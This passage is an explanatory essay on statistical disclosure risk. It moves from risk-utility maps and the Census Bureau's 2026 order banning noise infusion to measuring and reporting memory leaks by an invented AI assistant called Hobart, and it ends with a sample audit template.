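In 2001, the statistician George Duncan and colleagues proposed plotting the choice on a chart, the risk and utility map. Each version of a release that the office is considering becomes a point, with disclosure risk R on one axis and usefulness (utility) U on the other. A table with single years of age might score high on both, and the same table with ten-year age bands lower on both. The office fixes the highest risk it will tolerate, r, and then publishes the version with

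the largest U among all versions with R ≤ r

The map also shows which versions to discard at once because another is both safer and more useful, but it does not supply r. Statistical offices mostly rely on fixed limits, such as a minimum count of 5 or 10 in a table, or the 10% that Skinner and Elliot suggested for unique matches. In its guidance on publishing clinical trial reports, the European Medicines Agency suggests a limit of 0.09 on the chance of identifying a patient, which is roughly the risk for someone whose record matches those of ten other people. These limits are conventions, and no theory shows that a count of 10 is safe but 9 is not.

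The table below is a simple map of three memory settings for the imaginary assistant Hobart, with all figures invented. Risk is the share of test users whose planted sensitive fact reached the wrong person within a month.

| Memory setting | Utility: requests that got the memories they needed | Risk: all 2,000 test users | Risk: the 200 test users with a serious illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every note is available in every session | 90% | 12% | 40% |
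| Hobart reads sensitive notes only when the user raises the subject | 82% | 3% | 9% |
| Notes stay inside one project | 35% | 0.5% | 1% |

If the company tolerates a risk of 4%, the first setting fails and the second is the more useful of the two that pass. The second setting's estimated risk has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, and it passes even at the top of that range. But under the second setting, the risk for users with a serious illness is 9%, with a plausible range of 6% to 14%. If the limit applied to them as well, only the third setting would pass, and Hobart would lose most of the benefit of memory. The company could instead keep notes about illness inside one project and use the second setting for everything else. This combination would be a new point on the map and would need its own test.

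The company should also convert the limit into a number of people. If leaks affected real users as often as test users, 4% would mean 80,000 of Hobart's two million users each month. The limit should probably be much lower for home addresses than for food preferences.

### A board that can refuse

The US Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board applies such limits. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, describes the board as an internal committee of 12 people that clears official releases in advance. A separate committee of executives sets the broader policy.

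For the 2030 census, Census Bureau staff agreed on what a good protection method should do before they compared methods. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists seven criteria. The method should let the Bureau assess both the risk and the damage to the statistics, and direct both protection and accuracy to where they matter most. It should also track risk as releases accumulate, and be transparent and feasible. The staff judged ten candidate methods by these criteria and chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee for the population counts of census blocks, and the executives agreed.

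Hobart's company could copy this order of work. It also needs a board, because the people who can block a release in its inventory mostly run the products concerned. The head of memory, for example, would have to delay their own feature. A board that includes people from outside the product teams and writes down its reasons would be harder to overrule quietly. Whoever is in charge of the company could still overrule it, as the Census Bureau's executives found in 2026.

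### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) is an order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles figures such as GDP. It makes coarsening the preferred protection for all their statistical products. They may use suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order bans noise infusion.

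The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. The review board's rules, updated in July, extend the ban to record swapping and to synthetic data used as a product's final protection. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, explains that random rounding is still possible outside the 2030 census if the executives approve it for each product. An office that rounds randomly to multiples of 5 might print a count of 7 as 5 with 60% probability and as 10 with 40% probability. The result is right on average but always off by 2 or 3, which is hard to distinguish from noise. According to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, the permitted random methods are those that leave the underlying records intact. However, adding noise to a finished count also leaves those records intact.

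The ban also exempts figures that are already public and research papers with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Roughly a dozen states share employment records with the Bureau under agreements that require noise, so products based on those records will keep the noise until the agreements change.

### Accuracy, trust and who decides

The government's main reasons are accuracy and trust. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order a "positive shift". At a statistics conference in August, officials added that noise is hard to explain to users, and argued that users can more easily see the effects of coarsening and suppression. A Commerce Department spokesperson blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" for undermining confidence, but did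 not respond when a reporter asked for examples, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

The argument about visibility is fair, since anyone can see a blank cell or a wide age band. The argument about accuracy is weaker, because a coarsened figure can be true and still be useless to a town that wants to know about its own residents. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, adds that modern methods often give more accurate figures than rounding does.

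Dwork and the co-signers of her post object that statisticians developed noise because the older methods failed for detailed local and business data. They say the order will bring less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They also consider the order political, and cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status. They reply that the law requires the Bureau to hide this kind of fact. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials denied any political aim.

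Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau made the officials' best point when he told the conference that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, agreed and argued that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a choice about acceptable risk. That seems right, because mathematics can show how much risk an epsilon of 17 allows but not whether the public should accept it.

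But the order does not set an acceptable level of risk. It rules out methods, a choice that several people in the audience thought should be left to the agency's experts. Officials said the Bureau would assess risk case by case, but Hart notes that they left open which method will replace formal privacy accounting. An office must be able to measure its risk to show that it has stayed within a limit. The executives of Hobart's company should therefore set the tolerable risk and leave the choice of method to the people who can test it.

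### Effects so far

On 4 August 2026, the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its largest household survey. The results came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that a check of sample tables found no conclusive evidence of lost detail compared with the previous four years. This is mildly reassuring, but most of these tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, where confidentiality is easiest to protect.

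The survey's five-year figures cover places of every size and will be a harder test. They normally appear in December, but the Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working towards a release in January 2027. That release will contain four years of data protected by the old methods. The first five-year file produced entirely under the new rules is due for 2029.

Accounts of the August conference differ on how much the public will lose. Hart reports that officials said they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo, relying on audience members' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire data sets. Both could be right if a product keeps its name but loses some of its tables. For the 2030 census, officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block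 figures for only some areas.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have challenged the order in court, and a new administration could revoke it before the 2030 census. The Bureau has also lost some of its independence and experience. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. In November, political appointees pushed out the head of the American Community Survey. *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an unnamed insider as saying that the delay to the survey had caused friction between her and the Bureau's leaders.

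### Secret settings and published ones

The Bureau kept its swapping rates secret because an intruder who knows the rate can tell how far to trust a match. If an office swapped a random 5% of households, a unique match would be right about 95% of the time. An intruder who doesn't know the rate can't rule out that it is 30%. But secrecy also stops honest readers from allowing for the error that swapping adds.

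The Bureau published its settings for the 2020 census, including epsilon, so that readers can allow for the noise. If Hobart's usage report adds noise at ε = 0.25 and shows a count of 140, the true count is between 128 and 152 with about 95% confidence.

Publishing the settings doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, but it lets outsiders practice attacks on a copy of the system and gives opponents something specific to object to. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the noise added to 2020 census data but later dropped the case. America First Legal, a conservative law group, brought another challenge in 2025. According to Loyola Law School's *S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), a court dismissed it in February 2026 because the deadline for suing had passed.

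A company that keeps its protection secret may not learn of a failure until someone exploits it, because outsiders can't test the protection. The Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables and published the results, although they showed that it had exposed some respondents. Critics of the June order now use that work. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to the standards of 1980, which the Bureau's simulated attacks had shown to be insufficient.

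### What AI companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe how their assistants' memory should work in their help pages and privacy notices. As of late 2026, none of them seems to publish measurements of how often its assistant leaks saved memories, within an account or between accounts.

System cards, the reports that companies release with new models, are unlikely to fill this gap on their own. They mainly cover tests of the model, while many memory leaks depend on the software around it, such as the code that looks up notes by account, manages shared caches and handles deletion. The companies have published measurements of some related risks.

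| Publication | What it measured | What an outside reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Clio paper | Private details left in summaries of 5,000 chats | The chats themselves, which are confidential |
| Google's VaultGemma report | Epsilon and memorisation for one small model | Whether the models behind Gemini have any similar protection |
| Meta's *CIMemories* | Leaks by eight models about ten invented people | How often Meta's own assistants leak real users' memories |

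Outsiders can test for same-user leaks with their own accounts, but they can't see whether deletion reaches every stored copy, whether the model a company tested is the one it now runs, or how many tests the company ran but didn't report. If a leak shows up in half of all tests, a company that runs five has about a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could publish only that one. A report should therefore list every channel in the inventory, including those nobody has tested.

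### A reporting template

Each tested channel needs an entry detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the test. The example covers messages from Hobart's agent to landlords, again with invented figures.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Channel | Messages from the agent to landlords |
| Intruder | A landlord who knows the applicant's name, age and job, asks up to 20 questions and uses a language model to guess the income band |
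| Sample | 2,000 invented applicants, with one conversation each |
| Baseline | The same language model, without the conversation, guessed the income band correctly for 22% |
| Result for everyone | 26% correct after the conversation |
| Result for unusual people | For 200 applicants with an untypical income for their job, 24% correct, against a baseline of 3% |
| Uncertainty | 24% to 28% for everyone, and 19% to 30% for unusual people |
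| Date and version | 1 December 2026, with the model, memory settings and confidentiality instructions then in use |
| Tolerable risk and decision | At most 5 percentage points above the baseline in either group; the board refused the release |
| What triggers a new test | Any change to the model, memory or instructions; a newly connected app; a reported leak; a better attack; or six months without a test |

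The overall result was four points above the baseline and would have passed. The board refused because the gap was 21 points for the 200 unusual applicants.

The six-month limit exists because risk can rise even when a product hasn't changed. The 2010 census tables were the same as when they were published when the Census Bureau rebuilt records from them, and the Bureau's leaders acknowledged in August 2026 that AI tools are creating new ways to re-identify people. Each entry should also name the person who will switch the feature off if it fails a later test, and set a deadline for doing so.
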